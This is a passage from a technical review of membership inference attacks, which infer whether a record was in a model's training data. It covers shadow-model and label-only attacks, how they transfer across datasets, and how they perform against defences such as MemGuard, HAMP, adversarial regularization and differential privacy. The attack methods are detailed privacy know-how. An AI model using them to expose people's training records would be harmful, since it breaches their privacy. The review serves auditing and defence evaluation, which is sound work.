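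In both papers, the researchers uploaded public datasets to the service and had it train the target and shadow models, so they did not attack another company's product.

### Models trained by Google and Amazon

Shokri and colleagues attacked models trained on two commercial services. Google's Prediction API offered no settings, while Amazon ML let customers choose the maximum number of passes through the data and the strength of a penalty on large weights, which is meant to limit overfitting. Each service trained a target model on 10,000 shopping records in 100 classes, and the attacker trained 20 shadow models on the same service.

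The table gives the attack's median precision over the classes. For comparison, the last column gives the correctness baseline's precision on a balanced test set, calculated from the two accuracies.

| Target | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack, median precision | Correctness baseline, precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 99.9% | 65.6% | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Amazon, default (10 passes) | 94.1% | 46.8% | 0.74 | 0.67 |
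| Amazon, 100 passes | 100% | 50.4% | 0.84 | 0.66 |

Recall was close to 1 for all three. The paper's introduction calls 0.94 and 0.74 "accuracy", but they are precision figures.

The Google model leaked the most even though it had the smallest generalization gap, at 34 percentage points against 47 and 50 for the Amazon models. Shokri and colleagues conclude that a model's type and structure affect leakage, as does overfitting. On Amazon's default settings, the attack was only 0.07 more precise than checking whether the model's prediction was right.

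They then had Google's service train models on other datasets, and on the same shopping records grouped into fewer classes.

| Dataset | Classes | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack precision | Correctness baseline, precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 2 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 0.503 | 0.502 |
| MNIST | 10 | 98.4% | 92.8% | 0.517 | 0.515 |
| Purchase | 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 0.505 | 0.504 |
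| Purchase | 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 0.550 | 0.536 |
| Purchase | 20 | 100% | 78.1% | 0.590 | 0.561 |
| Purchase | 50 | 100% | 69.3% | 0.860 | 0.591 |
| Purchase | 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 0.935 | 0.603 |
| Locations | 30 | 100% | 67.3% | 0.678 | 0.598 |

On Adult, MNIST and the two-class shopping task, the attack was barely better than guessing and no more than 0.002 above the baseline. Shokri and colleagues suggest that it may have done poorly on Adult because the model was hardly overfitted and because, with two classes, the attacker effectively sees only one number.

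The number of classes can't fully explain the rise in the attack's precision, though the rise fits Shokri and colleagues' view that a model with more classes has to remember more. Precision jumped from 0.590 to 0.860 between 20 and 50 classes, while the generalization gap grew only from 22 to 31 points. The location model had 30 classes and about the same gap as the 100-class shopping model, yet the attack's precision on it was only 0.678. Google's service may have chosen different types of model for different tasks, which the researchers couldn't have seen and which could account for some of these differences.

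Individual records can be exposed even when an attack performs near chance on average. *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) describes an attack that identified some training records of networks that weren't overfitted, including networks that predicted salaries and recognised MNIST digits. For the MNIST images it targeted, the attack could infer membership in 73.88% of the models, with a precision of 93.36%.

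### Synthetic and inaccurate shadow data

In the tests above, the attacker's shadow data were real records from the same population. Shokri and colleagues repeated the attack on Google's 100-class shopping model with two kinds of synthetic records. They produced one kind by searching for inputs that the target classifies confidently, and the other by drawing each feature independently from population statistics. The balanced accuracies in the table are calculated from the paper's precision and recall, assuming that these cover all classes together.

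| Shadow data | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real records | 0.935 | 0.994 | 0.96 |
| Drawn from feature statistics | 0.795 | 0.991 | 0.87 |
| Found by querying the target | 0.896 | 0.526 | 0.73 |

The paper's introduction cites the last attack as evidence that an attacker with no prior knowledge of the training data can reach 90% accuracy, but that figure is again precision. The attack missed nearly half the members, and its balanced accuracy was much closer to the correctness baseline's 0.67 than to the 0.96 achieved with real records. The attack based on feature statistics was better overall, but it also used 20 shadow models rather than 8, so the type of data may not explain the entire difference.

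The search-based attack also had a precision below 0.1 on a few classes, where calling every record a member would give about 0.5. Each of these classes made up less than 0.6% of the target's training data, and some had fewer than 30 records out of 10,000. Shokri and colleagues explain that the target had seen too few examples to be confident about these classes, so the search couldn't find representative records for them. People in small groups aren't necessarily safer, since an attacker with real records of those classes wouldn't need the search.

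For the third method, they attacked the location model using shadow data with some features replaced by random values. Precision was 0.678 with accurate data, 0.666 with 10% of the features replaced and 0.613 with 20%, while recall stayed at 0.98 or above. The correctness baseline, which only checks whether the prediction is right, has a precision of 0.598 on this model, so replacing 20% of the features removed most of the precision gained by using shadow models.

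### Shadow data with different classes

All three methods produce records in the target's format and with its classes. The original design requires those classes because it uses a separate attack model for each one.

The attack on sorted posteriors doesn't have this restriction, because its three input numbers aren't labeled with class names. In *ML-Leaks*, Salem and colleagues describe the shadow model in this attack as a way to learn how members differ from non-members in general, not as an imitation of the target. If an attack model learns from newsgroup posts that posteriors of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.005 usually indicate a member, the attacker can apply the same rule to a hospital's classifier.

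They tried this with many pairs of datasets. The table compares some results with those of the same attack using matched shadow data.

| Target | Shadow data | Precision / recall | With matched data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 images | Photographs of faces | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 images | Newsgroup posts | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Newsgroup posts | Purchase, 10 classes | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.88 / 0.86 |
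| Purchase, 100 classes, Google | Locations, Google | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.90 / 0.89 |
| Locations, Google | Purchase, 100 classes, Google | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.89 / 0.86 |

In the last two rows, Google's service trained both the target and the shadow model. Mismatched shadow data lowered the attack's score by about ten points on the shopping model and by less on the location model. On the newsgroup model, the attack did better when the shadow model was trained on shopping data than when it was trained on other newsgroup posts.

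The attack failed on other pairs of datasets. To find out why, Salem and colleagues plotted the top three posteriors of members and non-members for two pairs. With CIFAR-100 and the newsgroup posts, the members of both datasets formed one cluster and the non-members formed another, with one boundary between them. The attack didn't transfer between MNIST and the ten-class shopping data, where the plot showed no clear clusters.

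For the attack to transfer, the confidence level that separates members from non-members must be similar in the shadow and target models, and similar subject matter does not guarantee this. Suppose the shadow model gives most members a largest posterior above 0.95 and most non-members one near 0.60. The attack model might then learn a threshold of about 0.80. If the target is a digit classifier that gives even new images 0.99, the attack labels almost every record a member and does no better than guessing. If the target rarely gives any record more than 0.70, the attack labels almost every record a non-member.

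Salem and colleagues could see which shadow datasets worked because they knew the target's members. An attacker who doesn't know any members would have to guess which dataset to use. When Salem and colleagues compare this attack with their others, they use its best result for each target, which overstates what such an attacker could expect. Hui and colleagues also warn that shadow-model attacks depend heavily on how well the shadow model transfers to the target, which was one of their reasons for designing an attack that doesn't use a shadow model.

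### Why the Google results don't show which attack is better

Both papers report attacks on shopping and location models trained by Google. On the shopping task with matched data, the precision and recall that Shokri and colleagues report for the original attack correspond to a balanced accuracy of 0.96. The sorted attack scored about 0.89, if its published recall is an average over members and non-members, as seems likely. On the location data, the sorted attack scored higher, at about 0.86 compared with about 0.76 for the original attack.

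These figures come from different target models. Shokri and colleagues trained their shopping target on 10,000 records, while Salem and colleagues used a quarter of the dataset, or about 49,000 records if they kept every record. Each group also ran its own clustering to define the classes, so the tasks may have differed in difficulty. Both groups trained their location models on roughly 1,200 records, but the service could have changed its algorithm between the two studies without announcing it.

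The tests with mismatched data differ even more. Shokri and colleagues used synthetic or noisy versions of the target's own kind of record, whereas Salem and colleagues used real records of another kind. These results don't show how the original design would have done with the location data, because that design can't use shadow data whose classes differ from the target's unless it is modified.

The matter would also be hard to settle now. Google shut down the Prediction API on April 30, 2018, and Google Cloud shut down a later service, Legacy AI Platform Prediction, on April 7, 2025. According to AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning?*, Amazon no longer updates Amazon Machine Learning or accepts new users for it, and recommends its SageMaker AI platform instead. The published figures therefore describe how two old services handled customers' data, and an owner can't use them to determine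 how much a model trained on a current platform leaks.

Current platforms may also return less information. *XposedMIA* (November 2026) assumes a service resembling Amazon's SageMaker Clarify or Google's Vertex AI that gives users the predicted label and an explanation, but no probabilities. The assumed service also limits the number of queries per user and filters out series of closely related ones. Neither attack on the posterior vector would work there as designed. The paper's attacker uses the explanations instead, and needs a small set of known members and non-members to set a threshold.

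### Later tests on image classifiers

In *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR*, He and colleagues tested mismatched shadow data again, using the top-three attack. Against a CIFAR-100 classifier, the attack was 96.0% accurate with CIFAR-100 shadow data and 95.8% accurate with photographs of 80 kinds of scenes. Changing the shadow model's design also made little difference. Against a ResNet34 network trained on 20 kinds of scenes, accuracy was 95.4% with a ResNet34 shadow model and 94.7% with a smaller ResNet18.

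They also built a shadow dataset from the internet. For each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, they collected about 550 images from the Korean website Naver, then cropped and shrank them to CIFAR size. Against a ResNet18 target, the attack was 98.3% accurate with these images and 98.2% with real CIFAR-100 data. Accuracy stayed above 95% when the shadow model and the target had different designs.

He and colleagues conclude that an attacker doesn't need shadow data from the target's distribution. This seems right for the targets they tested, but those were heavily overfitted. When a target's outputs on members and non-members are far apart, even a badly placed boundary can separate them. If the target generalizes better, the outputs are closer together and the boundary has to be more accurate.

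Other researchers have run a harder test with CINIC-10, a dataset that combines CIFAR-10 images with ImageNet images of the same ten classes. They train the target on images from one source and the shadow models on images from the other, so the classes match but the pictures differ somewhat in style.

Wang and colleagues trained the target on the ImageNet part and the shadow models on the CIFAR-10 part. Four label-aware attacks, including LiRA, had AUCs between 0.499 and 0.506, no better than guessing. With matched data, the same attacks had AUCs between 0.53 and 0.78 on three network designs. Combining the four attacks raised the AUC to between 0.78 and 0.80 even with mismatched data. Since a combination can't contain information that its parts lack, the separate attacks must have held some signal that their own scores didn't properly reflect.

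Carlini and colleagues ran the test in the other direction, with a CIFAR-10 target and 128 shadow models trained on ImageNet images. The mismatch reduced LiRA's true-positive rate, but its AUC was much higher than with matched data, which they couldn't explain. They also found that including some of the target's training records in the shadow data made no difference to LiRA, although Shokri and colleagues had expected such overlap to help the original attack.

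Three more studies found that this kind of mismatch weakens attacks, though not always by much. *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory* (2022) reports lower performance in most cases, and *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) reports an effect on every attack tested. In *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024), the mismatch noticeably reduced the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

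The experiments don't establish that attacks on sorted posteriors are robust to mismatched data and label-aware attacks aren't, because the experiments differ in their targets as well as their attacks. How an attack uses its shadow models may matter more than whether it uses the true label. LiRA needs shadow models that respond to each record much as the target would, while the top-three attack uses its shadow model only to learn a general rule about confidence.

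### When a class is missing from the shadow data

*Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* examines a more extreme mismatch, in which the attacker has no shadow data for the class being tested. The motivating case is an auditor who wants to check whether a model was trained on child sexual abuse material but can't legally collect such images to train shadow models. Similar restrictions can apply to medical records and proprietary data.

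They trained each target on half of a dataset and gave the attacker the other half with one class removed. The attacker then ran LiRA with 16 shadow models, none of which had trained on the record under test. This version of the attack tests whether the target's score for the true label is unusually high compared with the shadow models' scores.

Suppose the hospital's classifier predicts short, medium and long stays, but the attacker has no records of long stays:

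1. The shadow models never see a long stay in training, so they learn to give that class a probability near zero, say 0.001.
2. The target did train on long stays. It gives one long-stay patient who was in the training data a p_y of 0.85 and another who wasn't a p_y of 0.60.
3. Compared with 0.001, both values are extraordinarily high.
4. The attack declares both patients members.

The attacker could raise the threshold until few non-members pass. But the shadow models now give him almost no information about which long-stay patients are hard to predict, and LiRA is normally strong because it uses that information. He has little more than the target's own score, which would explain why LiRA did no better than a single threshold.

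On CIFAR-100, with its classes merged into 20 larger groups, LiRA found an average of 1.4% of the missing group's members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 1% for random guessing. RMIA, a newer attack that also compares the target with reference models, often did worse than LiRA because its score exaggerates the target's confidence on the missing class.

The researchers propose using quantile regression, an existing attack that needs no shadow models. The attacker queries the target with known non-members and trains a second model on the resulting scores to predict a threshold from a record's features. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that 99% of non-members like that record would fall below. If the target's actual score for the record is higher, the attacker declares the record a member.

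Their score is the gap between the target's two largest logits, the raw numbers that a network converts into probabilities. This gap equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two largest posteriors, so an attacker can calculate it from sorted posteriors without the true label. For the patient whose posteriors are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, the gap is log(0.85/0.10), or 2.14. If the second model predicts that 99% of non-members like this patient would have a gap below 1.9, the attacker declares the patient a member.

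This attack found 3.8% of the missing group's members on CIFAR-100, nearly three times as many as LiRA. For one group it found 11 times as many, but results for single groups are noisy because each group had only 500 non-members, so a 1% false-positive rate is five images. On CINIC-10, its lead was small. When some classes were missing, it found up to twice as many members as RMIA on the Texas hospital data and up to six times as many on newsgroup posts.

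On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the attack found about 3.8% of the members in classes the attacker had no data for, whether there were 100 such classes or 900. With data from every class, it found 9.0% of members. The researchers think the attack carries over to new classes because it learns features that go with high or low confidence in many classes, perhaps a cluttered background.

They also prove that the false-positive rate stays at its intended level under a condition on how the missing classes differ from the others. The condition is that a linear function of the second model's features gives, for each record, the ratio between how common such records are in the full data and in the attacker's data. The proof doesn't guarantee that the attack will find any members.

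An auditor should be cautious about relying on this attack. If one in ten of the tested records were members, a true-positive rate of 3.8% and a false-positive rate of 1% would give a precision of about 0.30, so most of the flagged records would be non-members. The attack's advantage is also limited to low false-positive rates. It had a higher AUC than the other attacks on the hospital and newsgroup data, but RMIA had a higher AUC on CINIC-10, and the results on CIFAR-100 were inconclusive.

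### Whether sorted posteriors avoid the problem

An attack that never looks at the true label might seem immune to these false positives.

The researchers tried removing the true label from LiRA by using the same gap between the top two logits as its score. On CINIC-10 with a class missing from the shadow data, this attack did even worse than LiRA with the true label, probably because the shadow models still have to assign the record to some class. Shadow models trained without trucks may classify a truck as a car with high confidence, and that confidence does little to predict how confident a model trained on trucks would be.

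The top-three attack from *ML-Leaks* can't make this error because it never compares the target's output on a truck with a shadow model's output on the same truck. It could still make mistakes if the target were unusually confident about trucks, because a rule learned from the other classes would then label many new trucks as members.

*Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* doesn't test the top-three attack, so it's unknown whether that attack would do better than LiRA here. The cross-dataset experiments are somewhat encouraging, since the attack worked on CIFAR-100 even when the shadow model was trained on newsgroup posts and had seen none of CIFAR-100's classes. But those target models were badly overfitted, and the scores were averages, which don't show how many members the attack would find at a false-positive rate of 1%.

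There is also evidence that attacks on sorted posteriors produce many false positives on unfamiliar records. Hintersdorf and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 classifiers images from STL-10, a collection with similar content and style that neither the target nor the shadow model had trained on. The attacks they tested, including the top-three attack, labeled more than a third of these images as members. The experiment didn't test the effect of missing classes, because the shadow data included all of them, but it shows that an attack that doesn't use the true label can still mistake non-members for members when the target is confident about records it has never seen.

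## How the choice of attack changes the verdict on a defence

A model's owner can try to prevent membership inference by changing the model's training or its outputs. Researchers usually test such a defence by attacking the defended model and checking whether the attack still does better than guessing. If the attack doesn't, the model may have stopped leaking membership information, or the defence may have removed only the information that this attack uses.

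### MemGuard

Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019), in *MemGuard*, proposed a defence that leaves the trained model alone and adds noise to each posterior vector before the user receives it. The defender first trains an attack model of his own, the defence classifier, which takes a posterior vector and returns a probability of membership. For each query, he looks for noise that brings this probability as close to 0.5 as possible on average, under these constraints:

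- The top class stays the same.
- The noisy values are still probabilities that add up to 1.
- The average distortion, meaning the sum of the absolute changes to the entries, stays within a budget.

The defender aims for 0.5 and not for a wrong answer because an attacker who knew about the defence could reverse wrong answers.

Suppose the hospital classifier returns short 0.10, medium 0.85, long 0.05 for a patient. MemGuard might change this to 0.25, 0.45, 0.30, which is a distortion of 0.80. The prediction is still "medium", but the high confidence that suggested membership is gone. If the distortion budget is only 0.40, MemGuard adds this noise with probability 0.5 and otherwise returns the true vector. It bases the random choice on the record, so repeating the query gives the same answer. Otherwise, an attacker could receive both vectors for one record and might work out which was genuine.

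Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard with five trained attacks.

| Attack model | Posterior vector | True label | Adapted to MemGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | Sorted | No | No |
| Random forest | Sorted | No | No |
| Network designed by Nasr and colleagues | In class order | Yes | No |
| Neural network, also trained on noisy vectors | Sorted | No | Yes |
| Neural network, with rounded probabilities | Sorted | No | Yes |

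With enough noise, all five attackers did only about as well as guessing. On the location classifier, this took an average distortion of about 0.8. But none of them both knew the true label and adapted to the defence.

Song and Mittal repeated the evaluation with simple thresholds. The table gives attack accuracy before and after the defence.

| Attack | Location, undefended | Location, MemGuard | Texas, undefended | Texas, MemGuard |
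| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best attack in the original evaluation | 81.1% | 50.1% | 74.0% | 50.3% |
| Entropy | 61.6% | 52.1% | 66.6% | 54.6% |
| p_y | 76.3% | 69.1% | 79.0% | 74.1% |
| Modified entropy | 78.1% | 68.8% | 79.4% | 74.0% |
| Correctness baseline | 68.7% | 68.7% | 74.2% | 74.2% |

An owner who tested the Texas classifier with entropy alone would conclude that MemGuard had nearly stopped membership inference, but an attacker who knew the true labels could still guess membership correctly three times in four. The entropy attack also used the true label to choose its thresholds, so an attack without the label would probably have done slightly worse.

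MemGuard always keeps the top class, so the model classifies the same members and non-members correctly as before. Its training and test accuracy therefore don't change, and neither does the correctness baseline of (1 + g)/2. The same is true of any defence that alters probabilities but keeps every predicted label.

MemGuard removed most of what the probabilities revealed beyond correctness, since the p_y attack fell to roughly the level of the baseline. It couldn't have done much more. Song and Mittal say the defence classifier takes the true label as an input, but in Jia and colleagues' paper it takes only the vector. A defender normally doesn't know the true label of a record a user submits.

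The failure of the label-aware network is more surprising, because its inputs showed whether each prediction was correct, and that alone would have been enough to score 68.7% on the location classifier. The attacker hadn't adapted the network to MemGuard, so the network had presumably learned to rely on confidence, which MemGuard then disguised.

Song and Mittal argue that the attacker should always adapt to the defence by applying it to his own shadow models, then setting thresholds or training an attack model on the defended outputs. They find both of Jia and colleagues' adaptive attacks too weak, because rounding doesn't help when the noise is large and a model trained on noisy vectors generalizes badly to new ones.

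He et al. used an attacker who knew the defence and trained the shadow model with it. On CIFAR-100, MemGuard lowered the average accuracy of the best attack only from 0.976 to 0.939. Their label-only attack scores almost the same, 0.940, with or without MemGuard. It alters an image until the predicted label changes, on the theory that members need a larger alteration.

### Later defences that hide confidence

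Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this approach "confidence masking" and consider it insufficient, but researchers have continued to propose versions of it. HAMP, from *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023), trains the model to be less confident and also replaces the probabilities it returns. The replacement works as follows:

1. The defender gives the model an input of random noise and sorts the resulting scores.
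2. He assigns the highest score to the class that the model ranked first for the real record, the next highest to the second class, and so on.

If the noise input produced 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the hospital patient's vector would become short 0.35, medium 0.40, long 0.25. Sorting would turn this into 0.40, 0.35, 0.25, which another patient could also get. An attacker who uses only the sorted posteriors therefore learns nothing about the record from them, even if they know exactly how HAMP works. An attacker who also knows the true label can still check whether the predicted label, "medium", is right.

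Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, built an attack that exploits this weakness, and Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, reproduced it. The attacker queries the model with 18 slightly shifted or mirrored versions of an image and records whether each predicted label matches the dataset label. A simple classifier, trained on the same kind of data from shadow models, turns these 18 bits into a membership score. Against HAMP, the attack found 28.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

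Those members were images that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled and planted in the training data. A model rarely predicts an image's assigned wrong label unless it has memorised the image, so the test approximates the worst case, and an ordinary member would be much harder to find.

Modi and colleagues ran the same attack against their own defence, which repeatedly drops the most unusual records during training. The attack found only 0.95% of the planted members. A label-only attack does so much worse here because this defence removes the vulnerable records instead of disguising the output. But such a filter is particularly good at catching planted mislabeled images, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary records that stay in the training data.

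*Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) criticises HAMP for suppressing confidence equally on every query, regardless of risk. Adjusting the noise to each query may preserve more useful information, but it can't lower the correctness baseline unless it changes some predictions. The same weakness appears in language models. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack that estimates a model's hidden probabilities from similarities in meaning. The paper argues that MemGuard can't stop this attack because MemGuard's noise leaves the predicted label unchanged.

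### Adversarial regularization

Nasr and colleagues tried to remove the leak during training. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. An attack network learns to distinguish the classifier's training records from a separate set of reference records. It receives the posterior vector and the true label.
2. The classifier adjusts its weights to predict well and, at the same time, to make its training records look less like members to the attack network.

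The setting λ controls how much weight the classifier's training gives to misleading the attack. On the 100-class shopping data, raising λ from 0 to 3 cut the attack's accuracy from 67.6% to about 51.7% and the classifier's test accuracy from 80.1% to 76.5%. Nasr and colleagues argue that, if the classifier and attack networks are both flexible enough and training reaches an equilibrium, no attack on the outputs can do better than guessing.

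Their own figures show that training had not gone that far. The last column of the table applies the correctness-baseline formula to their published accuracies.

| Defended classifier | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Reported attack accuracy | Correctness baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase | 92.2% | 76.5% | 51.6% | 57.9% |
| Texas | 55.0% | 47.5% | 51.0% | 53.8% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 66.3% | 43.6% | 50.7% | 61.4% |
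| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 80.3% | 67.6% | 51.0% | 56.4% |

The scoring method, which doesn't count correct guesses, explains part of the difference, but an attacker who knows the labels could run the baseline instead.

Song and Mittal retrained the defended classifiers, and their attacks reached 59.5% accuracy on Purchase and 58.6% on Texas. Even the entropy attack, which doesn't use the true label, reached 55.8% on Purchase, compared with the 51.6% reported for a network that had the label as an input. An attack that uses the label is therefore not always a strong test of a defence. The classifier had been trained to mislead one particular network, and other attackers can use a different method.

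Song and Mittal also asked whether the defence was worth the accuracy it lost. Overfitting tends to grow as training continues, so an owner can reduce leakage simply by stopping sooner. They therefore compared each defended classifier with an undefended one whose training they had stopped at about the same test accuracy.

| Classifier | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Best attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
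| Purchase, adversarial regularization | 92.7% | 76.6% | 59.5% |
| Purchase, early stopping | 92.9% | 76.4% | 59.2% |
| Texas, adversarial regularization | 56.6% | 46.4% | 58.6% |
| Texas, early stopping | 59.3% | 47.9% | 59.5% |

On Purchase, when Song and Mittal trained the undefended classifier to completion, the best attack on it was 67.1% accurate. The defence lowered this to 59.5%, but early stopping does the same without an attack network or reference data, so the drop is not much of a success for the defence. On Texas, the defended classifier leaked slightly less but was also less accurate.

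He et al. found that adversarial regularization lowered the best attack's accuracy by 0.057 on CIFAR-10 but by at most 0.012 on their other five datasets. They suggest that the defence is less effective when there are many classes because a reference set of fixed size then has few records per class.

A naive attack can also make a defence look more effective than it is in settings other than classification. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) studies tokenizers, which split text into units for language models. Removing selected tokens reduced a naive attack's AUC to 0.548, but an attack adapted to the defence reached 0.694.

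### Restricting the output and reducing overfitting

"Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models", which introduced the shadow-model attack, also tests four simple defences: returning fewer classes, rounding the probabilities, raising the temperature to spread probability more evenly across the classes, and training with L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights.

| Change to the model | Purchase, test accuracy | Purchase, attack accuracy | Texas, test accuracy | Texas, attack accuracy |
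| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66% | 92% | 55% | 83% |
| Return the top three classes | 66% | 92% | 55% | 83% |
| Return the top class with its probability | 66% | 89% | 55% | 82% |
| Return the predicted label only | 66% | 66% | 55% | 73% |
| Round to one decimal place | 66% | 89% | 55% | 81% |
| Temperature of 20 | 66% | 84% | 55% | 76% |
| L2 penalty of 0.001 | 72% | 77% | 56% | 66% |
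| L2 penalty of 0.01 (Purchase) or 0.005 (Texas) | 63% | 53% | 35% | 52% |

Returning only the top three classes doesn't affect the top-three attack on sorted posteriors, which uses only those three. Returning only the predicted label would disable that attack, because there would be no probabilities to sort. The label-aware attack still scored 66% and 73%. If these models classified nearly all their members correctly, the correctness baseline would be about 67% and 73%, so checking whether the predicted label is correct could by itself explain the attack's remaining success.

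If the owner only raises the temperature on a finished model's outputs, an attacker who knows the temperature can undo the change. At a temperature of 5, for example, the vector 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 becomes about 0.45, 0.29, 0.26. The attacker can raise each of these values to the fifth power and rescale the results to add up to 1, which recovers the original vector apart from rounding errors.

The moderate L2 penalty was the most useful change in the table. On Purchase, it lowered the attack's accuracy by 15 points while raising the model's own test accuracy by 6. A stronger penalty almost stopped the attack but reduced the model's test accuracy, severely on Texas. Nasr and colleagues found a larger loss with a different network on Purchase, where the penalty that lowered their attack's accuracy to 50.6% also lowered test accuracy to 32.1%.

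Later findings on the L2 penalty are mixed. Choquette-Choo and colleagues concluded that strong L2 regularization and differential privacy were the only defences at the time that meaningfully reduced leakage. *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) classifies weight decay, a close relative of the L2 penalty, as ineffective and random cropping of images as effective. The strength of the penalty may explain the disagreement. He and colleagues also favour randomly altering the training images, which improved test accuracy and reduced leakage. Their adapted attack altered its own images in the same way, but regained only some of the performance it had lost to the defence.

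*ML-Leaks* proposed two other ways to reduce overfitting. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. Model stacking trains two classifiers on separate data, then trains a third on different data to combine their outputs. When Jia and colleagues tested stacking on three datasets, it kept the attack's accuracy between 50.0% and 50.8%, but it changed 56.3% of predicted labels on the location data, 37.9% on Texas and 18.3% on a set of tissue images.

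Jia and colleagues concluded that MemGuard offered a better trade-off than stacking, dropout, L2 regularization, adversarial regularization or differentially private training. But in that comparison they measured privacy only with the neural network attack on sorted posteriors. Including the correctness baseline might have changed the ranking, because dropout and L2 regularization can narrow the generalization gap, which MemGuard cannot do.

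### Label smoothing

Label smoothing is a common training technique that seems like it should protect members. It sets the target for p_y below 1 and divides the remainder equally among the other classes. With three classes, the targets might be 0.80 for the true label and 0.10 for each of the others.

He et al. found that smoothing increased leakage on almost all their datasets. On CIFAR-100, the best attack's average accuracy rose from 0.976 to 0.988, even though the generalization gap narrowed slightly, from 67.5 to 66.3 points. In *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, smoothing raised the share of Texas members that an attack identified from 3.87% to 5.61%.

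He and colleagues explain the increase by the probabilities of the wrong classes. The smoothed targets teach the model to make these probabilities equal for members, but it does so less well for records it hasn't seen. Take two patients who both had medium stays:

| Patient | Short | Medium (p_y) | Long | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Non-member | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 |

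A threshold on p_y gives both patients the same answer, although the attacker knows the true label. A threshold on entropy ranks them in the wrong order, because it treats low entropy as a sign of membership and the member has the higher entropy. An attack model that receives the sorted vectors 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, 0.17, 0.03 could learn to tell them apart, provided the attacker also trained the shadow model with smoothing. In this example, the label-free attack has useful information that a label-aware threshold ignores. With 100 classes, the three largest posteriors would contain only part of the pattern, so the attacker might need the whole vector.

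This may not account for the whole increase, because He and colleagues averaged the results of whichever attack did best on each target. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest another cause. When they retrained two image classifiers with smoothing, test accuracy and the precision of all three of their label-free attacks improved. They found that the smoothed models were less overconfident about unfamiliar images, which made members easier to tell from non-members. An owner who uses smoothing should therefore test the model with an attack on the full vector as well as a threshold on p_y.

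### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the outcome of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let E be any set of possible trained models. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such choice,

Pr[training on D gives a model in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in E] + δ

Suppose D contains the record under attack and D′ is the same dataset without it. If E is the set of models for which the attacker would guess "member", the probability on the left is his true-positive rate and the one on the right is his false-positive rate. This gives

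TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Whether the attacker sorts the posteriors, looks up p_y or inspects the weights, his guess depends only on the trained model and on things he already knew, such as the true label. Some set E therefore describes the guess, and the limit applies. As Aerni and colleagues point out, the rates here are probabilities over repeated training runs for a particular record, so the limit holds for the most exposed record and not just the average one.

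With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can have a true-positive rate of at most 0.27%, and no attack can have a balanced accuracy much above 0.73. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula allows any true-positive rate at the same false-positive rate. Exchanging D and D′ gives a second limit, but it is still 99.97%. The guarantee covers only one record at a time, so for a patient with five hospital visits in the data, the limit for all five together depends on 5ε.

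The usual method, DP-SGD, limits the influence of each record on every training step and adds random noise. This can greatly reduce accuracy. Modi and colleagues cite a best result of 60% on CIFAR-10 with ε near 1, compared with over 99% for ordinary training, and report that exceeding 80% required an ε of about 8.

Known attacks usually do much worse than the formal limit allows. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) tested several versions of LiRA on models with ε = 8, and none came close to the limit. In *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026), four attacks, including LiRA, approached random guessing when ε was between about 6 and 9. But Modi and colleagues note that specially designed tests, some with planted records, have demonstrated leakage within 30% of the guaranteed ε. The formal limits are therefore not simply too cautious.

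When ε is large, the verdict again depends on the attack. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) reports tests on a genomic model that several participants trained together without pooling their data. The table gives the share of one participant's members that each attack found at a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

| Protection | LiRA variant | Ensemble attack |
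| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.31% | 46.15% |
| ε = 200 | 0% | 30.77% |
| ε = 10 | 0% | 0% |

LiRA was clearly the better attack on the undefended model. At ε = 200, an owner who used only LiRA would have found no leak, while the ensemble still identified four of the 13 members (30.77%). The test included only those 13 members and 103 non-members, so the exact figures mean little, but the reversal is still a good reason not to choose an attack by its performance on an undefended model.

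Some researchers use DP-SGD with so little noise that it offers no real guarantee. For one of their CIFAR-10 networks, He and colleagues calculated an ε of 4.34 billion. With the same default noise on CIFAR-100, the best attack's score fell from 0.976 to 0.746, but test accuracy dropped from 32.5% to 9.4%. Aerni and colleagues tuned the method much more carefully. At a CIFAR-10 accuracy of at least 88%, their version leaked less than HAMP and four other defences without guarantees, under attacks adapted to each defence. Because the formal limit is meaningless at that noise level, the evidence for its protection comes entirely from the attacks they ran.

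## Results at low false-positive rates and what auditors use now

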